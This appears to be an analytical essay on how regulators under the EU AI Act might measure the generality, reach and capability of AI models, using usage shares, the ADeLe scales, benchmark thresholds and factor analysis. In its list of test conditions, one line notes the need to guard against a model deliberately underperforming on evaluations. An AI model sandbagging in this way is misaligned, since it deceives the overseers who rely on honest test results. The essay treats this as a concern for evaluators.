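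A model may score low for many reasons besides narrow ability. Anthropic says that coding is probably over-represented in its data because it advertises Claude as a coding model. The price may be too high for casual users, or the law may prevent hospitals from using the model. If a developer sold a very capable model only through a programming tool, the model could score near zero. A model that nobody outside the company has used has no usage shares, so its score is undefined on the day its legal duties begin.

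Regulators could avoid part of the problem by sorting uses by task instead of by the customer's industry. The spelling corrector's work would then all fall into one class, and its index would be 0. O*NET is not ideal for this because it lists tasks by occupation. A program that types up recordings might count as doing two different tasks if a court and a doctor both use it.

With suitable classes, wide use would be some evidence of wide competence, since people tend to stop using a tool that keeps failing. But the presence of a task in the data does not prove that the model does it well. Anthropic found that Claude succeeded less often at tasks that would take a person longer. Narrow use would be even weaker evidence of narrow competence, because the model may have abilities that its customers don't need.

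### Reach

EU law already uses one measure of how far a single model has spread. Annex XIII of the AI Act, *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* (2024), lists what the Commission must consider when it decides whether to place a model in the systemic risk tier. The list begins with technical criteria such as the number of parameters, the training data, the training compute and evaluation results. It also covers reach, through the number of registered end-users and whether the model has "a high impact on the internal market due to ...", which the Commission must presume if the model is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union.

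The presumption depends on availability, so it can apply to a model that 10,000 businesses can access but rarely use. It doesn't automatically place the model in the tier, because reach is one of several criteria the Commission has to weigh.

The Act does not explain how to count users. Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) developed a method in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre. They define reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model, for example by typing a question into a chatbot. Reading an article that the chatbot wrote does not count. They argue that if indirect contact counted, almost every internet user would be within reach of every major model.

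Under their proposal, the companies that make a model available would report three numbers each month:

- registered users who sent the model more than a set number of requests through a website or app;
- for services without registration, the number of internet addresses that did the same;
- users who sent more than a set number of requests through an API.

The minimum number of requests should exclude people who try a model only once but include casual users. The regulator would then add up the reports for each model.

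API figures alone would be far too low, because a company that builds a travel-planning app on a model may have one API account and two million customers. Röttger and colleagues therefore want the app company to report its users too. This counts the company as an API user and counts some people twice because they use the model through two services, but the researchers expect the overall effect to be negligible.

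They reject two easier methods. Public signs of popularity, such as downloads, web searches and news coverage, don't show how many people in the EU used a model in a given month, and some are easy to manipulate. Surveys fail because most people know that they use ChatGPT but don't know which version of which model is answering. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), for example, reports that more than a billion people use ChatGPT, but that figure is for the product, which has run on many models.

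The proposal has two thresholds. A company would start reporting once it had thousands of users, and Röttger and colleagues expect this to cover hundreds of companies. A model's reach would count towards its systemic risk only when the model affected millions of people. They can't be more exact because nobody knows how many users most models have, so they suggest collecting reports for several months before setting the final figures. They also leave open whether the Act gives the Commission the power to demand such reports.

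The researchers count users because a small fault can matter if enough people encounter it. A chatbot that slightly favours one side of a political question may have little influence on any one reader but a noticeable influence on a country. Such a model doesn't need to be especially capable. The researchers think these harms are less severe than those they associate with the most advanced models, but are almost certainly already happening.

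Reach measures the scale of a model's use, not its breadth. Röttger and colleagues assume that a regulator can't know what people's conversations are about, so their numbers record only that someone used the model. Suppose a developer sells a general-purpose model only to 10,000 European law firms. The model meets the presumption in Annex XIII, but its concentration index across sectors is 0. If the developer then replaces most of those firms with hospitals, farms and schools, keeping the total at 10,000, the model's breadth of use grows but its reach stays the same.

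The concentration index has the opposite limitation, because it depends only on each sector's share of use. If every sector used a model a thousand times as much, the index would not change. A regulator who wants to know both the number of users and the variety of uses has to measure them separately.

### What the economists' tools can offer

A regulator who adopted the concentration index could also draw on several decades of experience with its faults. The patent studies suggest that the regulator should fix the classes in advance, calculate the score at several levels of detail, and compare only models that have been on the market for the same length of time. For usage data, the regulator would also need to decide which products to include and over what period, and to ask for separate figures for each model. OpenAI already publishes monthly shares of messages by O*NET work activity, and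 Anthropic starts from O*NET tasks, so at least these two large developers could use a common list of classes.

The monthly reports that Röttger and colleagues propose could include the shares alongside the number of users. Clio shows that a company can sort conversations by subject without having its staff read them. Small companies that host other developers' models would find the additional reporting harder, and some may have promised customers not to inspect their traffic. A developer that releases a model for anyone to download has no record of what people do with their copies, so any index based on the developer's data would leave out that use.

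Such reports would be most useful for monitoring a model after release. In February 2026, Anthropic found that two kinds of automated work, contacting sales prospects it had found and financial trading, had at least doubled their share of API traffic in three months. The trading work included programs that watched markets and proposed investments. A financial supervisor who learned of this within weeks could ask which firms were involved and whether many of them were relying on the same model. Productivity statistics might take years to show any effect, and the supervisor could not tell from them which model was responsible.

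## How can generality be measured by testing a model?

A regulator can test a model before its release, without waiting for patents, users or productivity statistics, and the result applies to that particular model. The AI Act's criterion is whether a model can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", so the obvious test would be to list tasks, try the model on each, and count the successes.

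### Counting tasks

In 2022, while legislators were negotiating the Act, Nicolas Moës of The Future Society suggested a count of this kind. The EU would keep an official list of tasks, and a system would be general purpose if one could reasonably expect it to do, for example, ten of them without substantial modification. Moës offered this as a temporary definition and preferred a standard EU test with a pass mark.

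Uuk, Gutierrez and Tamkin (2023), in *Operationalising the Definition of General Purpose AI Systems*, looked for lists that could serve this purpose. O*NET lists about 19,500 tasks and groups them into about 300 broader activities. BIG-bench, a collection of tests for language models, has 213 tasks, such as identifying legal moves in a chess position. Ten tasks would be 0.05 per cent of O*NET's long list, 3 per cent of its short list, and 5 per cent of BIG-bench. The long list treats recommending an economic policy and advising on one as separate tasks, so a system could gain two points for a single skill. Someone would also have to update the list as new products create new tasks.

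Uuk and colleagues compared counting with three other approaches:

- **Performance** is how well a system does each task. A basic autocomplete program could in theory finish a complex report, but the result would be poor.
- **Adaptability** is how easily a system takes on a new task. The game AI Dungeon used the language model GPT-3 for fantasy role-play, but players found prompts that made it do other things. A facial recognition system does not allow this.
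- **Emergence** is the appearance of new abilities as developers increase a model's size, data or training compute. Developers can't always predict these abilities, and if nobody has observed any, that does not show that a system is narrow.

Uuk and colleagues suggested that a system should qualify if it passed an agreed threshold on any one of the four approaches, though they thought these worked best together. A weakness of this rule is that the autocomplete program might qualify on the number of tasks alone. They set no thresholds, and they were writing about an early draft of the Act that was even vaguer than the final text. In a survey they cite, 45 per cent of EU start-ups said their systems met the draft definition, and another 13 per cent were not sure.

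### Graded scales

Other researchers have proposed grades instead of a yes-or-no answer. Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe five levels of artificial general intelligence: Emerging, Competent, Expert, Virtuoso and Superhuman. These levels depend on what percentile of the human population a system matches, as Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) explain in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) grade AI agents on generality separately from autonomy, efficacy and the complexity of their goals. The separation is useful because a system can be highly autonomous but very narrow, such as a program that trades shares without supervision.

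Unlike a count of tasks, percentiles define what "competently" means. But someone still has to choose the tasks and the people to compare the system with, and a regulator would have to decide which grade triggers a legal duty.

### Four domains out of fourteen

The most detailed proposal for the AI Act is the framework that Burden and colleagues wrote for the Commission's Joint Research Centre. They replace the list of tasks with a short list of cognitive domains, which are abilities that some tasks require and others do not. For example, summarizing a lecture and answering a customer's complaint are different tasks, but both require comprehension. Burden and colleagues assume that a model competent across enough domains can also perform a wide range of tasks.

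The domains come indirectly from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence, which many intelligence tests use. The theory places general intelligence at the top of a hierarchy, above ten broad abilities and then more than 70 narrow ones. Tolan and colleagues (2021) expanded on it to produce 14 abilities relevant to AI: memory, sensorimotor interaction, visual processing, auditory processing, attention and search, planning, comprehension and expression, communication, emotion and self-control, navigation, conceptualization and learning, quantitative and logical reasoning, social understanding, and metacognition (awareness of one's own knowledge and thinking).

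Burden and colleagues keep four of these:

- **Attention and search** is the ability to find relevant information, such as one clause in a long contract.
- **Comprehension and compositional expression** covers understanding ideas and expressing them.
- **Conceptualization, learning and abstraction** is the ability to generalize from examples or learn from instructions.
- **Quantitative and logical reasoning** covers working with numbers and drawing conclusions from premises.

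They shortened the list partly to spare developers the work of testing all 14. They also argue that a model can be general without having every ability. A chatbot cannot handle physical objects, for example, but most office work does not require it to. They consider the four a minimum and accept that a different selection might be defensible. However, they do not explain why they left out planning or social understanding, which many everyday tasks depend on.

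Before scoring, the assessor excludes models that cannot take instructions for new tasks, whether through text, speech or worked examples. This would remove a chess program and the Commission's transcription model. The assessor then tests each remaining model in a form it can handle. A speech model would receive and answer the questions in speech. A model that works with several kinds of input and output needs to be competent in only one of them.

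### Rating the questions

Burden and colleagues reject the simplest way to score a domain, averaging a model's results on existing benchmarks, because benchmarks differ in difficulty and in how easily a model can guess the answers. Microsoft's *ADeLe* reports that the same model can score above 90 per cent on one test of "reasoning" and below 15 per cent on another.

They recommend a procedure called ADeLe (Annotated Demand Levels), which all four of them helped to develop. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) introduced it in an earlier version of *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. ADeLe rates every question on 18 demands, each on a scale from 0 (no demand) to 5+. Eleven of the demands are cognitive abilities and five are areas of knowledge. The other two are how unusual the question is and how long it takes. Ten simple sums take longer than one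 and give more chances for mistakes, but they don't require better arithmetic. ADeLe separately records how hard the answer is to guess.

A classic psychology problem shows how the ratings work. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. Where will Sally look for it? This problem might be level 0 for quantitative reasoning but level 4 for social understanding, because the answer depends on Sally's false belief.

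Each level has a written description and three example questions. The researchers gave these to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. To check the results, five people rated a sample and agreed on a level for each question. Their ratings correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.75 to 0.94, depending on the demand. This is good evidence that people and GPT-4o understand the descriptions similarly. It is not evidence that the levels are correct, because Zhou and colleagues point out that no independent set of correct levels exists.

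### How a model gets its score

Suppose an assessor wants to know how well a model handles level 3 logic. The assessor takes the questions with a 3 for logic and discards any with a higher rating on another demand. A level 3 logic puzzle that also needs level 5 chemistry has to go, because a wrong answer might reflect poor chemistry. The assessor works out the share of the remaining questions that the model answers correctly, does the same for the other levels, and fits a curve to the results:

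P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(k × (d − a)))

Here P is the chance of a correct answer, d is the difficulty level, and k is how steeply success falls as difficulty rises. The ability score, a, is the level at which the model succeeds half the time, because the exponent is zero when d equals a. If a model answers 80 per cent of level 3 questions and 20 per cent of level 5 questions correctly, the curve crosses 50 per cent at level 4, so its ability score is 4, even though it would get about half of the questions at that level wrong.

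Unlike an average, an ability score does not depend on how many hard questions a test contains. Meta's LLaMA-3.1-405B answered about 62 per cent of one set of natural science questions correctly and had an ability score of 4.3. Zhou and colleagues calculate that repeating the test's 699 level 5 questions 500 times would lower the model's average to below 40 per cent. The ability score would still be 4.3 because the model's success rate at each level would not change. The score also does not depend on which other models take the test, unlike a technology's rank in the job posting study, which depended on the other technologies being compared.

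The scores are less reliable near the top. Level 5+ includes everything from hard questions to nearly impossible ones, and the collection has very few good questions above level 5. To complete the curve, the researchers assume that every model's success rate falls to zero at an imaginary level 20. According to Zhou and colleagues, this assumption has half the total weight in the fit. A score above 5 therefore depends partly on assumed performance on questions the model was never given.

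### Comparing models with people

An ability score of 4 is not enough on its own to judge whether a model is competent. Burden and colleagues propose tying the levels to human performance, so that one person in 10 could answer a level 1 question, one in 100 a level 2 question, and in general one in 10^l a level l question.

This is practical at the lower levels, where researchers could recruit people online to answer a few hundred questions for each domain, with a few dozen people answering each question. But only about one person in 100,000 could answer a level 5 question, so researchers would need around 100,000 participants to expect one correct answer.

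Burden and colleagues suggest several ways around this. Researchers could measure success on moderately difficult questions and extrapolate to harder ones, or use a language model to pick out the hardest questions and give only those to experts. An expert's success would show that someone can answer the question, but not how rare such people are.

*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) uses a language model to estimate what share of the world's population could answer each question. The estimate takes account of people's schooling, what they have since forgotten, and the languages they speak. The difficulty level is then:

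L = −log(p)

where p is the estimated share. With logarithms to base 10, a question that one person in 1,000 can answer has a level of 3. This is much cheaper than testing 100,000 people, but it makes the legal standard depend on a language model's guess about human ability.

The choice of people matters as much as their number. If one adult in 1,000 can answer a chemistry question but half of chemistry graduates can, the question is level 3 for all adults and level 0.3 for the graduates. Burden and colleagues therefore want researchers to record participants' education and experience, and to match the group to the domain. They think a broad sample would suit language comprehension, while complex science might require people with technical training. But researchers could then judge a model's competence against ordinary adults in one domain and against specialists in another.

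Human norms could also change what a threshold means. Burden and colleagues used the existing ADeLe levels, which come from written descriptions, in their main analysis. They call 3.0 on this scale "intermediate" and 4.5 "well above average". If level 4 meant a question that only one person in 10,000 could answer, a threshold of 4.0 would be an extremely high standard of competence. A regulator who introduced human norms would therefore have to choose the threshold again.

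### Which tools may the model use?

A calculator can make up for a model's weak arithmetic, and a web search can supply facts the model never learned. Even a chat window matters, because nobody can give the model instructions without some kind of interface. Burden and colleagues say the regulator should choose the permitted tools in advance and give every model the same ones, but they don't specify which tools to permit.

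If the regulator bans tools, the test may understate what customers can do with a model once they build it into a product, but if it allows them, a strong search engine may make up for a model's weaknesses and conceal them. The Act's definition gives some support for allowing common tools, because it covers models that companies can integrate into other systems. A regulator could also test each model with and without tools to see how much the tools contribute.

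Other test conditions are simpler. The model should work without human help and with fixed settings. Assessors should also reword some questions, check whether any have leaked into the training data, and guard against the model doing badly on purpose.

### From scores to a decision

The assessor then has to turn the domain scores into a yes or no. One option is to average them and compare the average with a threshold. Burden and colleagues tried this on 15 models, five of which appear below.

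| Model | Mean score | Threshold 3.5 | Threshold 4.0 | Threshold 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 5.33 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Distilled Qwen, 14 billion parameters | 4.13 | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| GPT-4o | 3.90 | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| LLaMA-3.1-405B | 3.73 | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 2.30 | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Eight of the 15 models pass at a threshold of 3.5, four at 4.0 and only o1 at 4.5. Raising the threshold by half a point can therefore disqualify at least half of the models that passed.

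The type of average makes much less difference. The table uses the arithmetic mean, in which a high score in one domain can fully offset a low score in another. The geometric mean penalizes low scores more, and the harmonic mean penalizes them most. GPT-4o scores 3.90, 3.87 and 3.84 on the three averages. Switching between them doesn't change the status of any of the 15 models at a threshold of 3.5, 4.0 or 4.5.

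This is because most of the models have fairly even scores. A model with scores of 5, 5, 5 and 1 would have an arithmetic mean of 4.0, a geometric mean of 3.3 and a harmonic mean of 2.5. A specialized model might well have uneven scores like these, but all 15 models in the study are general language models of varying strength. The results therefore offer little evidence on how well the framework separates general models from narrow ones, or on which average would do it best.

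The other option is to count the domains in which a model reaches the threshold. Here are two invented models, with a threshold of 4.0 in each domain:

| Domain | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Attention and search | 4.3 | 4.6 |
| Comprehension and expression | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| Conceptualization and learning | 4.1 | 3.9 |
| Quantitative and logical reasoning | 3.6 | 3.9 |
| Mean | 4.05 | 4.25 |
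| Domains passed | 3 | 2 |

Both models pass if the rule uses the mean score. If the rule requires three domains out of four, only model A passes, even though model B has the higher mean. If it requires all four, neither passes. Burden and colleagues suggest three out of four as one possible requirement, since even the best models have occasional blind spots. In their tests, several models with scores close to the threshold switched between passing and failing when the required number of domains changed.

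The regulator would also have to decide how many scores to use. ADeLe measures comprehension separately from expression, and logical reasoning separately from quantitative reasoning, so the four domains produce six scores. If an average weighted all six equally, comprehension and expression together would count twice as much as attention and search, which share one score.

### GPT-4o and the threshold of 4.0

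Burden and colleagues write that a threshold of 4.0 seems to capture the models that people intuitively regard as general purpose, such as GPT-4o. But in their table, GPT-4o scores below 4.0 on all three averages. The chart they refer to classifies the models at thresholds 0.25 points apart, and the highest one GPT-4o can pass, given the scores in the table, is 3.75.

The error matters because agreement with intuition was one of the main arguments for a threshold of 4.0. At that threshold, GPT-4o, which OpenAI used in ChatGPT, would not count as a general-purpose model, but the distilled Qwen model would, although it has only 14 billion parameters. A threshold of 3.75 would include GPT-4o but exclude LLaMA-3.1-405B, which few people would call a narrow model.

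The small Qwen model probably does so well because of which domains the framework includes. DeepSeek developed it by distillation, training it on the outputs of R1, a stronger model that works through problems step by step before answering. Zhou and colleagues found that models of this kind did especially well on logic and mathematics, while knowledge depended mostly on model size, and small distilled models had less of it. ADeLe has five scores for knowledge, but the framework uses none of them. If it used them, the largest models would probably move up relative to the distilled Qwen.

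Burden and colleagues leave the choice of threshold to the authorities and recommend that the authorities publish their reasons and review the threshold regularly. Outside researchers developed the framework, and it does not represent the Commission's position.

### Newer models

The study's 15 models are now old. They include none of the eight leading models that Epoch AI, a research group, lists as released between August 2025 and June 2026, from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5. In May 2026, the project's website, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *ADeLe v1.0*, still showed ability profiles only for the original 15. Microsoft says GPT-5 makes measurable gains over standard models but does not give the model's scores.

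Today's leading models would almost certainly pass a threshold of 4.0, since o1 already scored 5.33. The best models now exceed the scale's range, but this matters little for deciding whether a model is general-purpose. The difficult cases are smaller and more specialized models, whose scores are more likely to fall within the range.

The systemic risk tier, by contrast, depends on how a model compares with the most advanced ones. If several models answer nearly all the questions correctly, it will be hard to tell from their scores which is more capable. Zhou and colleagues propose adding harder questions and a second set of descriptions for levels 5 to 10+, which assessors would apply only to questions already rated 5+. Older ratings would remain valid, so a regulator could extend the scale without moving the threshold for the general-purpose class.

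### Do human abilities suit machines?

A theory of human intelligence may be a poor guide to AI. People who are good at one kind of reasoning are often good at others, but a model can solve college-level mathematics and still fail at basic arithmetic. Some psychologists also think the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory oversimplifies human thought or leaves out creativity and practical problem-solving.

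Burden and colleagues reply that they use the theory mainly as inspiration and that applying it to AI requires "careful translation". The 14 abilities also draw on research into animals and AI. Zhou and colleagues think some human concepts, such as working memory and processing speed, are not very informative for machines. They add that people need to understand the scales, which is a reason to keep familiar concepts such as comprehension and reasoning.

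The best evidence for the scales is that they help predict which questions a model will get right. Zhou and colleagues trained a program to make these predictions from the difficulty ratings alone. Its score was how often it gave a higher chance of success to a question the model had answered correctly than to one it had got wrong, so guessing would score 0.5. The program averaged 0.84 on questions from familiar benchmarks and 0.75 on benchmarks left out of its training. A language model trained on the text of the questions instead also scored 0.84 on familiar benchmarks, but only 0.69 on new ones. The ratings therefore seem to capture something about difficulty that carries over to new tests.

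This supports ADeLe's full set of ratings more than it supports the framework's four domains. Zhou and colleagues found that six of the ratings predicted success almost as well as all 19. Only two of the six, abstraction and logical reasoning, belong to the framework's domains. The others were knowledge of formal sciences, recognizing relevant information, knowing the limits of one's own knowledge, and how hard the answer is to guess. Comprehension and expression were among the three ratings least useful for prediction. This may be partly because few questions in the collection demand much skill in expression. If so, the collection is also a weak test of that domain.

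A rating that predicts poorly can still describe an ability that every general-purpose model needs. But the framework depends on models that are competent in its chosen domains also tending to be competent across a wide range of tasks, and Burden and colleagues did not test this directly. To test it, researchers could classify a varied group of models, including some specialized ones, and then give them all a large set of unfamiliar tasks. If the models classified as general did no better than the others, the regulator would need different domains or a different threshold.

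## Do scores on many benchmarks show breadth or one underlying ability?

Developers usually publish a new model's results on a dozen or more benchmarks. Google announced Gemini 3 with results on nineteen, for example, as noted in Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*. A regulator might be tempted to average such a list and treat a high average as a sign of generality. But models with very different abilities can have the same average, as in these two invented cases:

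| Benchmark | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 72% | 98% |
| Medicine | 68% | 95% |
| Mathematics | 70% | 97% |
| Translation | 71% | 30% |
| Planning | 69% | 30% |
| Mean | 70% | 70% |
| Standard deviation | 1.4 points | 32.7 points |

If the pass mark is 60 per cent, model A is competent in all five subjects and model B in three. Low spread alone does not show breadth, since a model that scored 5 per cent in every subject would have no spread but would not be competent in any of them.

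How much this matters depends on how common profiles like model B's are. If models that are good at mathematics are nearly always good at translation too, a regulator can test a few subjects and infer the rest.

### Principal component analysis

Researchers investigate whether benchmark scores show breadth or one underlying ability with principal component analysis (PCA), which replaces many scores with a few numbers that preserve most of the differences between models. They make a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and put all the columns on the same scale. PCA then finds the weighted sum of the scores that varies most from model to model, which is called the first component. The second component captures as much of the remaining variation as possible, and so on.

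Similarly, people with long arms tend to have long legs, so a single number for body size can predict most of the measurements a tailor would take.

The first component is large when the benchmarks are strongly correlated. If there are k benchmarks and every pair has the same correlation, r, the first component's share of the variation is:

Share = (1 + (k − 1) × r) ÷ k

With 12 unrelated benchmarks, the share is 1/12, or 8 per cent. With a correlation of 0.8, it is 82 per cent.

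Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, applied principal component analysis to the scores of 77 language models on eight benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming and other skills. They wanted to predict models' performance on complex tasks from their scores on simple ones. The first component, roughly an average of all the benchmarks, explained nearly 80 per cent of the variation in scores, and the first three together explained about 97 per cent. The second component gave most weight to mathematics and code, and the third to programming.

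### One factor or several?

Earlier studies used factor analysis, a related method that separates what the benchmarks have in common from what is specific to each. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, studied 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors: comprehension, reasoning, and predicting the next piece of text. Together they explained 82 per cent of the variation in scores, and no single factor dominated. Models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning but worse at predicting text, so training that improves one ability may weaken another. However, the sample was small, and the statistical model fitted the data rather poorly.

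*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) analysed the results of 591 models on 12 tests and found one general factor and a smaller one for knowledge and reading. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) estimates that the general factor explains about 66 per cent of the variation in models' test results. The equivalent factor in people explains 40 to 50 per cent.

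Most studies from 2026 still find between one and three factors:

- *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) covers 156 models and ten benchmarks. One factor explains 75 per cent of the variation.
- In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), one factor explains almost 70 per cent, and two more are larger than chance would produce.
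- Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, used a leaderboard from July 2026. Among the 96 model configurations with scores on all 12 benchmarks, the first component explained 79 per cent, and no other was larger than chance would produce.

The number of factors also depends on the rule for which ones to keep. Zhu notes that Maimon and colleagues used a more lenient rule and found eight factors across 60 models and 44 benchmarks.

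Krakauer found signs that the general factor is weakening. On four benchmarks, the first component's share of the variance fell from 92 per cent for models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64 per cent for those released from September 2024, when models that reason step by step began to appear. But the later group had only four models, and even random scores can produce a large first component when there are so few models.

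Zhu also tested whether the smaller factors matter, by hiding one benchmark at a time and predicting its scores from the other eleven. For the four benchmarks meant to resemble paid work, a simple average of the other scores accounted for 77 per cent of the variation, and a version with three factors accounted for 81 per cent. The improvement disappeared with some prediction methods. Models therefore probably differ in more than one way, but an average captures most of the difference.

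### Why scores rise together

A dominant factor could reflect something simpler than general intelligence. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that it largely reflects model size, because larger models tend to do better at everything. Release date also matters, accounting for about half the variation in the dominant factor in Zhu's data.

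Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, and 0.68 between benchmarks from different subjects. But some of these benchmarks cover models released years apart, which limits what a regulator can infer from the correlations. A model from 2025 will beat one from 2019 on almost any test. The rankings of models released in the same month may vary much more from one benchmark to the next.

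Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the dominant factor. In a "deep" world, one ability underlies performance on many tasks, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of those tasks. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either world.

A weak second component in Epoch AI's data offers a little evidence for the contingent explanation. Models that scored high on it were good at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, but relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were OpenAI models. Epoch AI called the component "Claudiness" and suggested that it reflects Anthropic's decision to focus on coding agents.

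The difference matters because a regulator who tests only a few subjects is relying on the correlation between scores to continue. If that correlation is not inevitable, a developer could break it by investing in one industry and neglecting the rest.

### The proposal for high-impact capabilities

Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) turned Ruan and colleagues' method into a possible legal test in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, written for the Commission's Joint Research Centre. Under the AI Act, a model with "high-impact capabilities" falls in the systemic risk tier.

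The proposal uses six benchmarks:

- **MMLU-Pro** has multiple-choice questions on many subjects, with ten possible answers each.
- **GPQA-diamond** has difficult questions that can take a human expert more than half an hour.
- **MATH-level-5** is the hardest level of a mathematics benchmark.
- **HumanEval** has programming problems.
- **SWE-Bench-verified** tests coding agents. The researchers suggest using 50 of its 500 problems to save money.
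- **MLE-Bench** tests agents on machine learning engineering, and the proposal uses its "lite" version.

The regulator would run PCA on a table of existing models and use the first component as a score for general capability. The researchers demonstrated this with 33 models and the first four benchmarks. With results written as fractions, the equation was:

Score = 2.60a + 3.27b + 2.30c + 1.98d − 5.25

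Here a is the model's result on MMLU-Pro, b its result on GPQA-diamond, c on MATH-level-5 and d on HumanEval.

GPQA-diamond has the largest multiplier because models' scores on it were closer together, so each point gained means more. After adjusting for this difference in spread, the four benchmarks have nearly equal weights (23 to 26 per cent), so Hobbhahn and colleagues also offer a simpler version that could use a plain average.

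The threshold is the score of a reference model, which the regulator would choose. The researchers used GPT-4o as an illustration. Its score is:

(2.60 × 0.735) + (3.27 × 0.439) + (2.30 × 0.476) + (1.98 × 0.902) − 5.25 = 0.98

The study gives 0.99 because it used unrounded weights. Nine of the 33 models, including GPT-4o itself, reached this threshold. By July 2025, the researchers considered OpenAI's o1 or Claude Sonnet 4 a more realistic reference.

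The proposal has three stages, to avoid unnecessary testing of weaker models. A model that scores below 65 per cent on MMLU-Pro needs no further tests. The second stage requires at least 40 per cent on GPQA-diamond and 45 per cent on MATH-level-5. Only models that pass both stages take the remaining tests and receive an overall score. These percentages are illustrative too, and the table applies them to six of the models.

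| Model | MMLU-Pro | GPQA-diamond | MATH-level-5 | HumanEval | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 79.2% | 66.2% | 95.2% | 97.0% | 3.11 | Above threshold |
| GPT-4o | 73.5% | 43.9% | 47.6% | 90.2% | 0.99 | Sets threshold |
| Mistral Large | 69.7% | 41.9% | 55.6% | 86.6% | 0.94 | Out at stage 3 |
| LLaMA-3.1-405B | 73.2% | 35.9% | 45.2% | 82.9% | 0.52 | Out at stage 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 63.2% | 44.4% | 52.1% | 87.8% | 0.80 | Out at stage 1 |
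| DeepSeek-R1 | 49.9% | 7.1% | 26.5% | 22.6% | −2.66 | Out at stage 1 |

DeepSeek-R1's result is wrong because the model, one of the stronger ones of its time, repeatedly reached its output limit before giving an answer. Hobbhahn and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their data as a proof of concept with "many known failures". Such errors also affect the weights, which the researchers calculated from all 33 models.

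Removing one benchmark at a time produced rankings that agreed closely with the original, with a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.91 to 0.93, where 1 means an identical order. This suggests that the ranking as a whole is stable, but it is less reassuring for models near the threshold. Mistral Large missed the threshold by 0.05, so one change in rank could alter its legal status.

The score measures capability, on the assumption that a more capable model is also broader. Suppose a model gets 65 per cent on MMLU-Pro, 40 per cent on GPQA-diamond, 95 per cent on MATH-level-5 and 55 per cent on HumanEval. It barely passes the first two stages and is far worse than GPT-4o at programming, but its mathematics result raises its score to 1.02, which is enough to pass.

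### Separate measures of capability and generality

*General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) proposed measuring the two properties separately. Comparing raw scores, as with models A and B, assumes that 70 per cent in law is as hard to achieve as 70 per cent in planning. The paper instead sorts tasks by difficulty. By its definition, a fully general system solves every task up to some level of difficulty, whatever the subject, and none beyond it. A system that solves some hard tasks but fails at easier ones is less general.

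Let p(h) be the share of tasks of difficulty h that a model solves. Capability, C, is the area under the curve of p(h):

C = ∫ p(h) dh

The calculation also needs a quantity M, which gives more weight to success on harder tasks:

M = ∫ h × p(h) dh

Spread and generality are then:

Spread = √(2M − C²)

Generality = 1 ÷ spread

Here are three invented models:

| Difficulty | Model C | Model D | Model E |
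|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| 1 to 2 | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 to 3 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 to 4 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Capability | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| M | 2 | 2.5 | 4 |
| Spread | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Generality | Infinite | 1 | 0.5 |

For model E, capability is 4 × 0.5, or 2. Using the midpoint of each band, M is 0.5 × (0.5 + 1.5 + 2.5 + 3.5), or 4. The spread is therefore √(8 − 4), or 2. All three models have the same capability but differ greatly in generality. They would also have the same average on a test with equal numbers of questions in each band. If half the tasks at each level are mathematical, model E might be a specialist that solves every mathematics problem and nothing else.

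Hernández-Orallo and colleagues found a real case like this in a test in which people or programs complete a series of letters. Two programs that looked for arithmetic patterns did very well overall and solved some hard series. But they were less general than most of the 48 people who took the test, because they failed on easy series with other kinds of patterns.

Unlike a factor, this measure can be calculated for one system without comparing it to others. The researchers gave 23 maze puzzles to 496 people and found no dominant factor, since none explained more than about 12 per cent of the variation. Some individuals were still very general, solving nearly all the mazes up to a certain difficulty. Conversely, a dominant factor among existing AI models would not prove that a particular new model is general.

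The measure has two important weaknesses. It would give Model E the same generality whether the model was a specialist or failed half the time at everything. The result also depends on how tasks are rated for difficulty. A regulator could start from ADeLe's ratings, but would have to combine several kinds of difficulty into one number.

### When a breadth test is worth the trouble

If a single factor explains most of the variation in benchmark scores, a model's overall capability already predicts most of its individual scores, and a separate test of breadth adds little. A breadth test is more useful if models score unevenly across benchmarks, because it can reveal weaknesses that are not visible in the average score.

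Candidates for the systemic risk tier are mostly leading language models whose developers try to improve everything at once. The factor studies cover models of this kind and suggest a capability test would usually be enough. A regulator might still want a breadth test for a model like DeepSeek's distilled Qwen, which is strong at reasoning for its size but weaker on factual knowledge.

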